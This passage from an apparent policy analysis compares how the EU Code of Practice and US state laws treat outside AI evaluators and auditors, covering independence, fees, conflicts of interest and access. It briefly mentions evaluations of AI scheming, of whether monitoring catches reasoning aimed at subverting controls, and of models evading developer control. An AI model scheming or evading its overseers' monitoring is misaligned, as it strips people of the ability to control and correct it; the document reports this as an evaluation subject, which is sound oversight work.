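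The dispute is weak evidence about whether METR is qualified, because it concerns the conduct of OpenAI and its employees. It is more relevant to whether an evaluator has adequate information. Embedded evaluators learn a great deal from talking to engineers, and engineers who fear for their jobs will say less. The agreement between the company and the evaluator could prevent many such disputes by specifying which staff may speak to the evaluator, about what, and through which channels. It should also specify what the evaluator must do with information it receives in other ways.

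OpenAI and METR reached an agreement on embedded assessment about five weeks after the dismissals, so OpenAI evidently still considered METR fit to receive confidential information.

### Apollo Research's fees, investors and products

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), by contrast, argues that evaluators deserve fair payment. Apollo generally asks clients to pay the market rate, but refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome. It also refuses separate grants or investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company.

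Charging fees is compatible with the Code as long as Apollo Research could survive without any one client, but Apollo does not disclose how much each client pays. Staff time gives a rough estimate of OpenAI's current share. Apollo's *About* page lists about 36 staff, six of whom will spend four months at OpenAI. That is 24 of 432 staff-months in a year, or 5.6%. If fees are proportional to staff time and OpenAI buys nothing else, its share of Apollo's fees would be well below the 10% or 15% that other fields treat as a threat to an auditor's independence. If the same team stayed for a full year, the share would reach about 17%.

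Apollo Research's change to a for-profit company makes its independence harder to assess. Apollo Research (2026) expected that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work, and raised money from investors led by the venture capital firm 50Y. Philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research. The investors' money may make Apollo Research less dependent on any single client, because savings would help it survive losing a contract. But investors expect growth, and the developers it evaluates are among its most valuable potential customers. Apollo Research names its investors but does not state how much they invested or what stakes they hold in AI companies.

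Apollo Research is also building a separate product arm that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. It is prioritizing companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents, so Apollo could end up selling software to a provider it also evaluates. Apollo's published conflict rules forbid separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates, but they do not mention product sales.

The conflict could affect Apollo Research's current work. Its team at OpenAI is examining, among other things, whether OpenAI would detect reasoning aimed at subverting its controls. Finding OpenAI's monitoring inadequate might help Apollo Research sell a monitoring product. If OpenAI already used that product, the team might hesitate to criticise it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI is a customer. A rule against selling monitoring tools to a company during an evaluation and for a year afterwards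 would remove most of the doubt.

Apollo Research reserves one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the company's mission above other considerations. It will reserve a second seat if the board grows to six. Mission directors will therefore hold a third of the votes and can raise objections, but the other directors can outvote them. This offers some protection, but Apollo's policy of refusing investment from companies it evaluates is the more important safeguard, because the Code's criterion is whether the signatory can control the evaluator.

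### Apollo Research's expertise and security

Apollo Research clearly has expertise in loss of control. It specialises in AI scheming, tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, and says it ran evaluations for all the major AI labs in 2025.

Apollo Research's specialism is narrow, though, and nothing in this record would qualify it to judge biological advice or a campaign to manipulate voters. One of its safety rules, a promise never to "actively train AI models for catastrophically dangerous behavior", could also limit the tests it can perform. The promise is sensible, but under the Code, evaluators should match the methods of a realistic attacker, who might retrain a model to behave that way. Another organisation, or the model's developer, might then have to supply the retrained model for an evaluation of misuse.

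Apollo Research's past work with OpenAI is both an advantage and a risk. Apollo has stress-tested OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming and studied how models' tendency to scheme changes during later stages of training, so few outsiders could know these methods as well. But after years of joint research, its evaluators may find it harder to conclude that an approach they helped to study has failed. OpenAI could have a team that took no part in that research check the most important conclusions.

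In a public summary of its security practices, Apollo Research describes role-based access, logging, and protection of devices and premises, and it limits access to sensitive information to as few people as practical. In November 2025 it was still working towards certification under SOC 2 Type II and the ISO standard for information security. The Code requires no certificate, so Apollo Research could already qualify on security, but a company would need details missing from the summary to confirm this.

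All new projects at Apollo Research start at the highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to make one more public has to justify the change. This protects confidential and dangerous information well, but it also means outsiders should not take Apollo's silence about a model as a sign that it found nothing.

### Transluce, SecureBio and the gaps between specialists

Transluce's work includes evaluating models, investigating incidents and training models that help people oversee other models. It also offers Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. These skills are useful for evaluating loss-of-control risk, particularly for finding suspicious behaviour in long records of an agent's actions. But the Code requires more than skill in building tools for other evaluators, so a company would have to show that Transluce's staff had tested models for the risk in question before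 Transluce could qualify for a given evaluation.

Transluce has an independence and transparency policy, which is a good start on the required conflict-of-interest policy. As with Apollo Research and its monitoring tools, there is a question of whether any company Transluce evaluates also pays to use its software.

SecureBio could supply the biological knowledge that the other three mostly lack. OpenAI used it for GPT-5, which suggests that the company found it competent and trustworthy but is little evidence of its independence. A signatory that chose SecureBio would have to give the AI Office the missing facts about its funding, testing experience and security.

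No organisation in the table has a clear record on harmful manipulation. If the Code requires outside testing for every specified risk, as the stronger reading suggests, a provider could hire all four organisations and still have to search for a fifth evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute has studied how models manipulate people's beliefs, but it cannot test every model for every company. A provider could therefore search in good faith, fail to find an evaluator, and rely on the exemption for failed searches.

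### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published its standard AEF-1 in December 2025. According to Adan and colleagues' description of the standard, an evaluator must at least be able to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally have access to its internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time for a thorough assessment, and the freedom to choose the scope and methods and decide how to present the results.

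AEF-1 applies to a specific evaluation, so an organisation can meet it in one project and fail to meet it in the next. This fits the Code well, because an evaluator's independence and access vary from one provider to another. However, most of AEF-1's conditions depend on the company's cooperation, so a fully qualified evaluator may fail to meet them through no fault of its own.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter on embedded evaluation sets rules against ownership by AI companies, other significant business with them, and rewards that depend on an evaluator's findings. METR appears to meet all three rules, unless the free tokens it receives count as significant business. Apollo Research meets the rules on ownership and rewards, but could break the rule on other business if it sold monitoring software to a company it was evaluating from within.

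Bak-Coleman uses a hypothetical case to show what AEF-1 can miss. A brother and sister ask their father to invest in their AI company. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and founds an evaluation organisation with money from the father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with as much equity as he gave up. He fears losing the offer and future evaluations, so he decides to write a favourable report.

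The Code handles this case somewhat better, although its ban on dependence might not cover the brother's funding, because the father's charity is neither the signatory nor its subsidiary. A conflict-of-interest policy could hardly be "suitable" if it allowed the brother to evaluate his sister's company while considering her job offer, and the company could not credibly describe him as free from its control. The AI Office would still have to find out about the family tie and the offer, which the Code does not expressly require anyone to declare.

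Bak-Coleman criticises Forum members' wider ties to the AI industry. Under the Code, these ties disqualify a member only if they amount to dependence on the company it is evaluating. However, they weaken the argument that one member's approval of another is independent evidence of the other's quality.

### Commercial evaluators and government institutes

Commercial evaluators usually find it easier than nonprofits to show operational independence. They can have their own computing power and engineers, and other income if a provider ends the relationship. Scale AI, which sells training data and testing services, announced an agreement to become the first independent model evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute. The company argued that efficient outside testing would spare governments the cost of building their own facilities.

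The government agreement is evidence of technical skill, but it does not establish independence under the Code. Financial independence is harder for such a firm to show, because the companies it evaluates may also buy its other services. Ownership can also be a problem. Meta took a large minority stake in Scale AI in 2025, so Scale AI would be a poor choice to evaluate Meta's models if Meta ever signed the Code. If Scale AI evaluated one of Meta's competitors, the Code's test would be whether Scale AI depended on that competitor. Meta's stake would raise the opposite concern, that Scale AI might gain from a harsh report.

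A government institute such as the UK AI Security Institute meets the financial and management criteria more easily than any organisation in the table. It may also have an advantage in testing for chemical and nuclear risks, where the most relevant knowledge is often classified. But like the others, it needs each company's permission to test an unreleased model.

Using an institute and a nonprofit together gives a provider two sets of skills, but the two may not be entirely separate. The UK AI Security Institute is both a partner of METR and a donor to it. This does not make METR dependent on any AI company, and the Code does not prohibit it. But if both reached the same reassuring conclusion about a model, the AI Office should check whether they used the same tests before giving the second report much additional weight.

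## How US state laws treat outside evaluators

Most of the companies that METR and Apollo Research test are American, so the same evaluator may have to satisfy both the Code and a US state law. The state laws require less in most respects. California and New York require large developers only to disclose how they use outside evaluators, and set no standards for the evaluators themselves. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028, and will set requirements for the auditor's competence and financial ties. California has also told a state agency to designate qualified verifiers, but developers don't have to hire one.

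### The companies and risks covered

The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their definitions. They apply to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Their duties on outside evaluation apply only to "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

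These laws apply whether or not a company agrees to them. Meta refused to sign the Code, but the state laws apply to it if it has trained a model above the compute threshold.

All three laws concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

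This list omits harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks. It also omits cyberattacks that a human directs from start to finish with the model's help, which the Code's cyber offence risk clearly includes. Specialists in either area would have work under the Code but no obvious role in the assessments the states require.

### Disclosure under California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025, and it is in force. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, a large developer must address third-party evaluation in two documents. Its published safety framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess both "the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of its mitigations. Its transparency report, due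 by the time it releases a new model, must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

A developer can satisfy the second duty by reporting that no outsider took part. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says a developer must disclose the involvement of outside evaluators, "if any". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* similarly calls the use of third parties under the California and New York laws a "self-described policy commitment".

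Such a commitment has some legal force, because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If a company promises in its framework to get an outside evaluation before every major release, skipping one breaks the law and can cost up to $1 million. A company that promises only to "consider" outside evaluation runs much less risk of breaking the law, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the promise vague.

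The committee's account of the bill does not define independence or competence, and it says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Under the bill, OpenAI could list Microsoft's red team as a third-party evaluator, as it did for GPT-5, without addressing the conflict of interest this would raise under the Code.

SB 53 provides an indirect check by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A developer that called an evaluator "independent" while keeping a contractual right to rewrite the evaluator's conclusions might well violate that rule. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a developer that never uses the word "independent" runs little risk of violating the rule.

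SB 53 gives the public more information about outside evaluators than the Code does. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts California's public reports with the EU's system, in which companies make similar disclosures directly to regulators. Readers of a Californian transparency report should at least learn whether outside evaluators took part, but the law's word "extent" doesn't clearly require the company to name them.

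### New York's RAISE Act as amended

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments replaced most of the bill's text with provisions modelled on SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

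The New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, which contains the amended text, follows California's law on outside evaluators almost word for word. A large developer's framework must cover the use of third parties, and its transparency report must summarise how far they were involved. The text defines neither "third party" nor "evaluator", so New York, like California, has no independence or competence test.

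New York's act differs in two ways. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, so a single sentence about working with outside experts would probably not be enough. The state's Department of Financial Services also has broad power to make rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The department might require more informative disclosures, such as the evaluator's name and who paid for the work. A rule requiring outside evaluation would be harder to defend, since the legislature chose to require disclosure instead.

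The amended RAISE Act does not require developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, though some published accounts, such as Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, list one among developers' duties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the audit was in earlier drafts but not in the final law.

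### The audits that California rejected

California's *SB 1047*, which came close to becoming law in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The auditor would have received unredacted materials as necessary and assessed the developer's compliance and internal controls in detail. The lead auditor would have signed the report, and the Attorney General could have read it without redactions.

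The bill called for an "independent audit" but left the rules for auditors to a state body, the Government Operations Agency. According to Inside Global Tech, the agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue them, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. The first audits could therefore have taken place a year before the rules were issued.

SB 1047 was stricter with auditors than any of the laws that followed. It barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in the report, and those who broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly could face civil penalties. The bill's ban on retaliation against whistleblowers also covered contractors and even "unpaid advisors" who worked on assessing the risk of critical harm.

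Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, originally required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee's analysis. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so SB 53 itself does not protect an outside evaluator who discovers that a developer has hidden a danger.

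### The 2025 California expert report

After the veto, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to advise on how the state should govern advanced AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), summed up its approach as "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI companies have not settled on norms for what to disclose about their models, and their report finds "systemic opacity" in important areas. Policymakers could begin by requiring companies to publish more, but published claims also need checking. Case studies of consumer products and energy persuaded Bommasani and colleagues that a state can use an industry's expertise while having others verify its safety claims and risk assessments.

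Companies can make that checking difficult, so the report recommends safe harbors, which would legally protect third-party evaluators who test a model in good faith. It presents third-party evaluation as one of three ways to increase transparency, along with whistleblower protections and the publication of information.

The report offers less support for compulsory audits than the word "verify" might suggest. Bommasani and colleagues call the scientific foundations of modern AI immature and note the lack of a rigorous science of evaluation. This is consistent with encouraging more testing by more people, but a yearly audit depends on auditors already having reliable standards to audit against.

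The committee's analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. The bill carries out those on published information and whistleblowers, but the committee's summary of it includes neither independent verification nor a safe harbor for evaluators. The Code comes closer to a safe harbor, since it forbids retaliation against evaluators who test a released model and follow the rules.

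### The Illinois audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require the independent audits that SB 1047 had proposed, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats the disclosure duties of the other two states and adds a yearly independent audit of large developers. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

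The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the act on safety frameworks. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could check most of this by reading documents and interviewing staff, without prompting the model.

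What the auditor must check therefore depends on the exact wording of the developer's framework. Suppose the framework commits the developer to have outsiders test every new model for biological risk for four weeks. The auditor has to find out whether that happened and report a two-week test as a deviation. If the framework mentions only "appropriate external input", the auditor may have to accept a single conversation with a biologist.

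To check compliance with the ban on misleading statements, an auditor might occasionally need to see test results or run new tests, for example if they doubt a developer's published claim that its model cannot help a novice make a weapon. The act gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. It is unclear whether "materials" includes the model itself, because the examples and restrictions that follow all concern documents.

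Illinois expressly allows a developer to restrict an auditor's note taking and copying, require the auditor to work on its premises, and impose confidentiality to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. GovAI's paper on embedded assessment warned about this kind of control over notes.

The audit report must list the personnel involved, their conflicts of interest, the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts, the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy permits. Under the Code, by contrast, an evaluator's name may never be made public.

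The EU's AI Office receives the Model Report with almost no redactions, whereas the Illinois authorities are entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report, even on request. The Illinois act exempts unredacted copies that the authorities hold from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters apparently expected some developers to provide them anyway.

In Illinois, a developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The EU's maximum is much higher, at 3% of global turnover, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The Illinois penalties also apply only to developers, so a careless auditor risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit under other laws, but not a fine under this act.

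### Who may serve as an Illinois auditor

As under the Code, the developer chooses the auditor. No state body approves the choice, but the Attorney General can sue if it does not meet the act's conditions.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. This is managerial experience, so an accounting firm that had hired two AI safety researchers for an earlier project could argue that it qualifies, even if nobody else at the firm had ever tested a model. A new organisation founded by three leading researchers might not qualify if it had never employed or contracted with anyone. The Code's expertise condition would probably favour the researchers' organisation over the accounting firm.

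Accounting firms have another advantage, since audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have long-established standards, but AI safety does not yet have settled equivalents. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard could help, though it covers model evaluations better than compliance audits.

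The act's one strict independence rule is that neither the developer nor the auditor may have "a financial interest in the other party". Meta's stake in Scale AI would therefore bar Scale AI from auditing Meta. The developer may pay for the audit, but the result may not affect whether it pays or how much.

"Financial interest" is a different test from the Code's "dependence". The invented cases in the table show how an evaluator could pass one and fail the other. The last column applies California's criteria for designated verifiers.

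| Evaluator's tie to the developer | The Code | Illinois | California designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 90% of its income from the developer's fees | Fails: financially dependent | Probably passes: the act allows fees | Doubtful: money must not affect its judgement |
| Owns $1,000 of the developer's shares | Probably passes with a suitable conflict policy | Fails: has a financial interest | Probably passes if it manages the conflict |
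| Developer owns 10% of it | Arguable: depends on influence | Fails: developer has a financial interest | Arguable: depends on influence |
| Receives a bonus if the report is favourable | Fails: not free from control | Fails: pay depends on the result | Fails: pay depends on the result |

The first two rows show the weakness of each approach. Illinois could accept an auditor that would go bankrupt without the developer's business, yet reject one that owns a trivial number of the developer's shares, because the act sets no minimum shareholding. However, its rule is easier to check, because a developer can quickly find out whether an auditor owns its shares, while judging dependence requires knowing the auditor's whole budget.

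The rule also applies to the "third party", which is normally an organisation. An auditor might therefore still qualify if one of its employees personally owns $400,000 of the developer's shares, though the published report must disclose that employee's conflict. Like the Code, the rule does not cover a donor who owns the developer's shares.

### California's designated verifiers

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that create official categories of AI auditor but don't require developers to hire one. The first, SB 813, covers independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government recognises as competent to check AI systems. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria and an application process, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Individuals, companies, nonprofits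 and academic institutions can apply.

Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess an AI system's risks, have staff with enough technical expertise, and manage conflicts of interest. It will also have procedures for suspending or terminating a designation for reasons such as false statements, conflicts of interest that impair independence, or lapses in cybersecurity.

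The independence criterion strongly resembles the Code's. It refers to "no operational or management dependence" on the party under assessment or its affiliates, and to freedom from that party's control "in reaching conclusions or making recommendations". The differences are instructive:

- SB 813 leaves out financial dependence. A separate clause allows payment at "reasonable market rates" and asks whether financial relationships affect the verifier's judgement.
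- Contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies apply "as appropriate", whereas the Code makes them part of the minimum.
- The agency must "consider" whether an applicant meets the criteria. That leaves it some room to weigh them, while an evaluator that fails the Code's definition is simply not independent.

SB 813 gives verifiers no right of access. Under the bill, developers do not have to engage a verifier to develop or operate an AI system in California, so a verifier gets only the access its client agrees to provide.

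CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a far more ambitious original version of the bill, in which the Attorney General would have designated private regulators for renewable three-year terms to certify models as safe. If a certified model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise.

That presumption would have been a strong incentive both to seek certification and to look for a lenient certifier. Legislators removed the presumption, and in the enacted version an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The remaining incentive is weaker and may not bring verifiers many clients until another law requires their services.

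According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the second bill requires the agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor and refer the case for enforcement.

AB 1405 has more concrete conflict rules than SB 813. A registered auditor may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the client during the audit, and may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. The family tie alone should disqualify the brother in Bak-Coleman's story, who evaluates his sister's company while she offers him a job. An earlier version of the bill would also have required a 12-month gap between working for a company and auditing it, in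 either order, but the enacted version does not.

Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these standards under certain conditions, because they already answer to the state's Board of Accountancy. Together with the Illinois wording, this suggests that American AI auditing may grow partly out of accounting. Accountants are disciplined about evidence and conflicts of interest, but they would have to hire people who can tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it.

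Model evaluators such as METR may not need to register for their ordinary work. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". If the registry uses the same definition, it would cover a review of whether a developer had followed its SB 53 framework, but not a test of whether a model can break into a network.

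Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two bills are a first step towards audit requirements and that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". Her prediction is optimistic for California, where the agency has until 2028 to publish criteria and until 2029 to open the registry.

### Other states and Congress

Several other legislatures have taken up the idea of licensed verifiers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* surveys the measures enacted or proposed as of October 2026.

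| Measure | Status in October 2026 | Who would license or select verifiers | Who must use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five in a pilot | Nobody |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in April 2026 | Nobody: commissions a study of the idea | Nobody |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | Attorney General | Nobody |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Developers of frontier models, twice a year |
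| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Very large frontier developers, twice a year |

Companies that pass verification in Connecticut can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, a version of the incentive that California dropped. Ohio's bill would require a licensed verifier to be independent of the AI industry, which seems broader than the Code's requirement of independence from one company. An evaluator that depends on fees from ten developers might qualify under the Code but not under Ohio's bill. The bill would also let the state revoke a licence if the verifier's methods became obsolete, which is useful because AI tests become outdated quickly.

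The federal proposals would be closer to the Code, because they combine compulsory checks with a risk-based purpose. They would also go further than the Code by having a government body license verifiers in advance. The discussion draft would protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That would encourage more organisations to enter the market, but it would remove one of the few penalties for careless work.

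Federal legislation could also displace the state laws. Pozza, Scott and White describe the administration's push for one federal AI law to replace a "patchwork" of state ones, and the discussion draft would override some state laws on AI governance. Both federal measures were still proposals in October 2026, so developers have to prepare for the New York and Illinois dates unless Congress or a court intervenes.

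Illinois's emergency management agency can designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of the state act, but only if those rules include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the act. A federal disclosure law without such audits would not meet that condition, though Congress could still expressly override the Illinois act.

### The case for a wider kind of verification

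*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that almost all these measures are too narrow. They focus on the most advanced models and on catastrophes, while most organisations that use AI need to know whether a particular tool works safely in their own setting. The same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the second use may need an independent check. The paper therefore proposes tying each finding to a specific version, purpose and setting, and requiring a new review when any of them changes.

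This argument is a good one for hiring software but less convincing for the dangers that the Code and the state laws address. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it has that ability wherever it is available, and a careful check of one hospital's chatbot would not find it. The authors also work for organisations with an interest in independent evaluation, and a wider remit would mean more demand for it.

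The paper's proposals on procedure apply to either kind of check. Before testing starts, the verifier would write down the question, the methods and the evidence it needs, then record any later changes and the reasons for them. An oversight body would judge whether the requests for access were proportionate, and an arbitration authority would make a binding decision if the company still refused. Neither the Code nor Illinois has such an authority, so an evaluator that is denied access can only complain in its report or to the regulator.

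Disputes about the findings would go to a panel of verifiers that had no part in the original work. The oversight body would receive the full record, while the public would get a statement of what the verifier tested, the overall result and the limitations. The regulator would therefore get more information than it does in Illinois, and the public would get more than it does under the Code. The system would also require three or four new institutions before the first evaluation, which is a lot to ask of a field with a few hundred full-time specialists.

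### The Code beside the state laws

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. This is true of disclosure, but the table shows much less agreement on who may evaluate a model or audit its developer.

| Measure | Binding or voluntary | Outside evaluation | Independence test | Expertise test | Access right | Who approves the evaluator |
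|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the AI Act | Required before release, with two exemptions | No financial, operational or management dependence; freedom from control | Knowledge of the specific risk and experience testing models | Adequate access to the model, information, time and resources | Nobody in advance; the AI Office can question the choice |
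| California SB 53 | Binding | Disclosed only | None | None | None | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Binding from January 2027 | Disclosed only | None | None | None | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding; audits from 2028 | Yearly compliance audit required; model evaluation only disclosed | No financial interest either way; no pay by result | Demonstrated competence, including experience hiring safety experts | All materials reasonably necessary | Nobody in advance; the Attorney General can sue |
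| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Neither | Operational and management independence, among the criteria to consider | Technical staff and skill in assessing risk, among the criteria to consider | None | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Binding on auditors from 2029 | Neither | No job talks during the audit; no relationship likely to impair independence | None in the official summary | None in the official summary | The agency registers auditors |
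| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yearly compliance audit | Left to agency rules | Left to agency rules | Unredacted materials as necessary | Agency rules, with approval by a board |

### Whether one evaluation could serve both regimes

An outside evaluation that satisfies the Code also gives a developer everything it needs for the disclosure duties in California, New York and Illinois. A developer can meet those duties without satisfying the Code, however, because it can fully disclose an evaluation by an outside evaluator who is unqualified or not independent.

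The Illinois audit is different, because it examines the developer's conduct over a year, while Appendix 3.5 requires tests of a particular model. Suppose a company plans to release a new model on 1 June 2028:

1. In April and May, an independent evaluator tests the model for cyber offence over 20 business days, as in the Code's example.
2. By 1 June, the company sends the AI Office its Model Report, including its reasons for choosing the evaluator. It also publishes a system card that summarises the evaluator's involvement, which covers all three states.
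3. In the autumn, an auditor examines whether the company followed its published framework, including any promise about outside testing. The company publishes a redacted audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The work in the first step and the work in the third cannot replace each other. But the auditor could use the evaluator's report as evidence if the evaluator's contract allows the company to share it. The audit could also help satisfy a different provision of the Code, Measure 8.1, which calls for external assurance, as appropriate, on whether a company's risk management is adequate. A detailed review of internal controls is a large part of that assurance.

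One organisation could do both jobs if it met both sets of requirements. It would have to be able to survive without the company's money, and neither could own shares in the other. It would also need specialists in offensive cybersecurity and people who know how to audit. METR appears to meet the conditions on ownership and income, but its record is in testing and in reviewing risk reports, not in auditing a company's compliance with a statute.

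Having one organisation do both the outside testing and the audit would save time, since it would already know the company's systems. But the auditor has to judge whether the company's outside testing matched its promises, so the organisation would be reviewing its own work. Neither the Code nor the Illinois act forbids this, so a careful company would at least use separate teams, and preferably separate organisations.

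Formal recognition between the regimes is limited. Illinois accepts only federal rules as a substitute for its own, so a company can't offer compliance with the Code instead. SB 813 is more open, because it requires the California agency to accept, where practicable, reports prepared for "substantially similar requirements" if they also satisfy California's. The clause isn't limited to American requirements, so work under the Code might support an evaluator's application to become a designated verifier.

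A Californian designation could help a company explain its choice of evaluator to the AI Office. It would show that a public body had looked at the evaluator's staff, methods and conflicts of interest. The company would still have to show that the evaluator had expertise in the particular risk and was financially independent of the company, because a general designation might not establish either.
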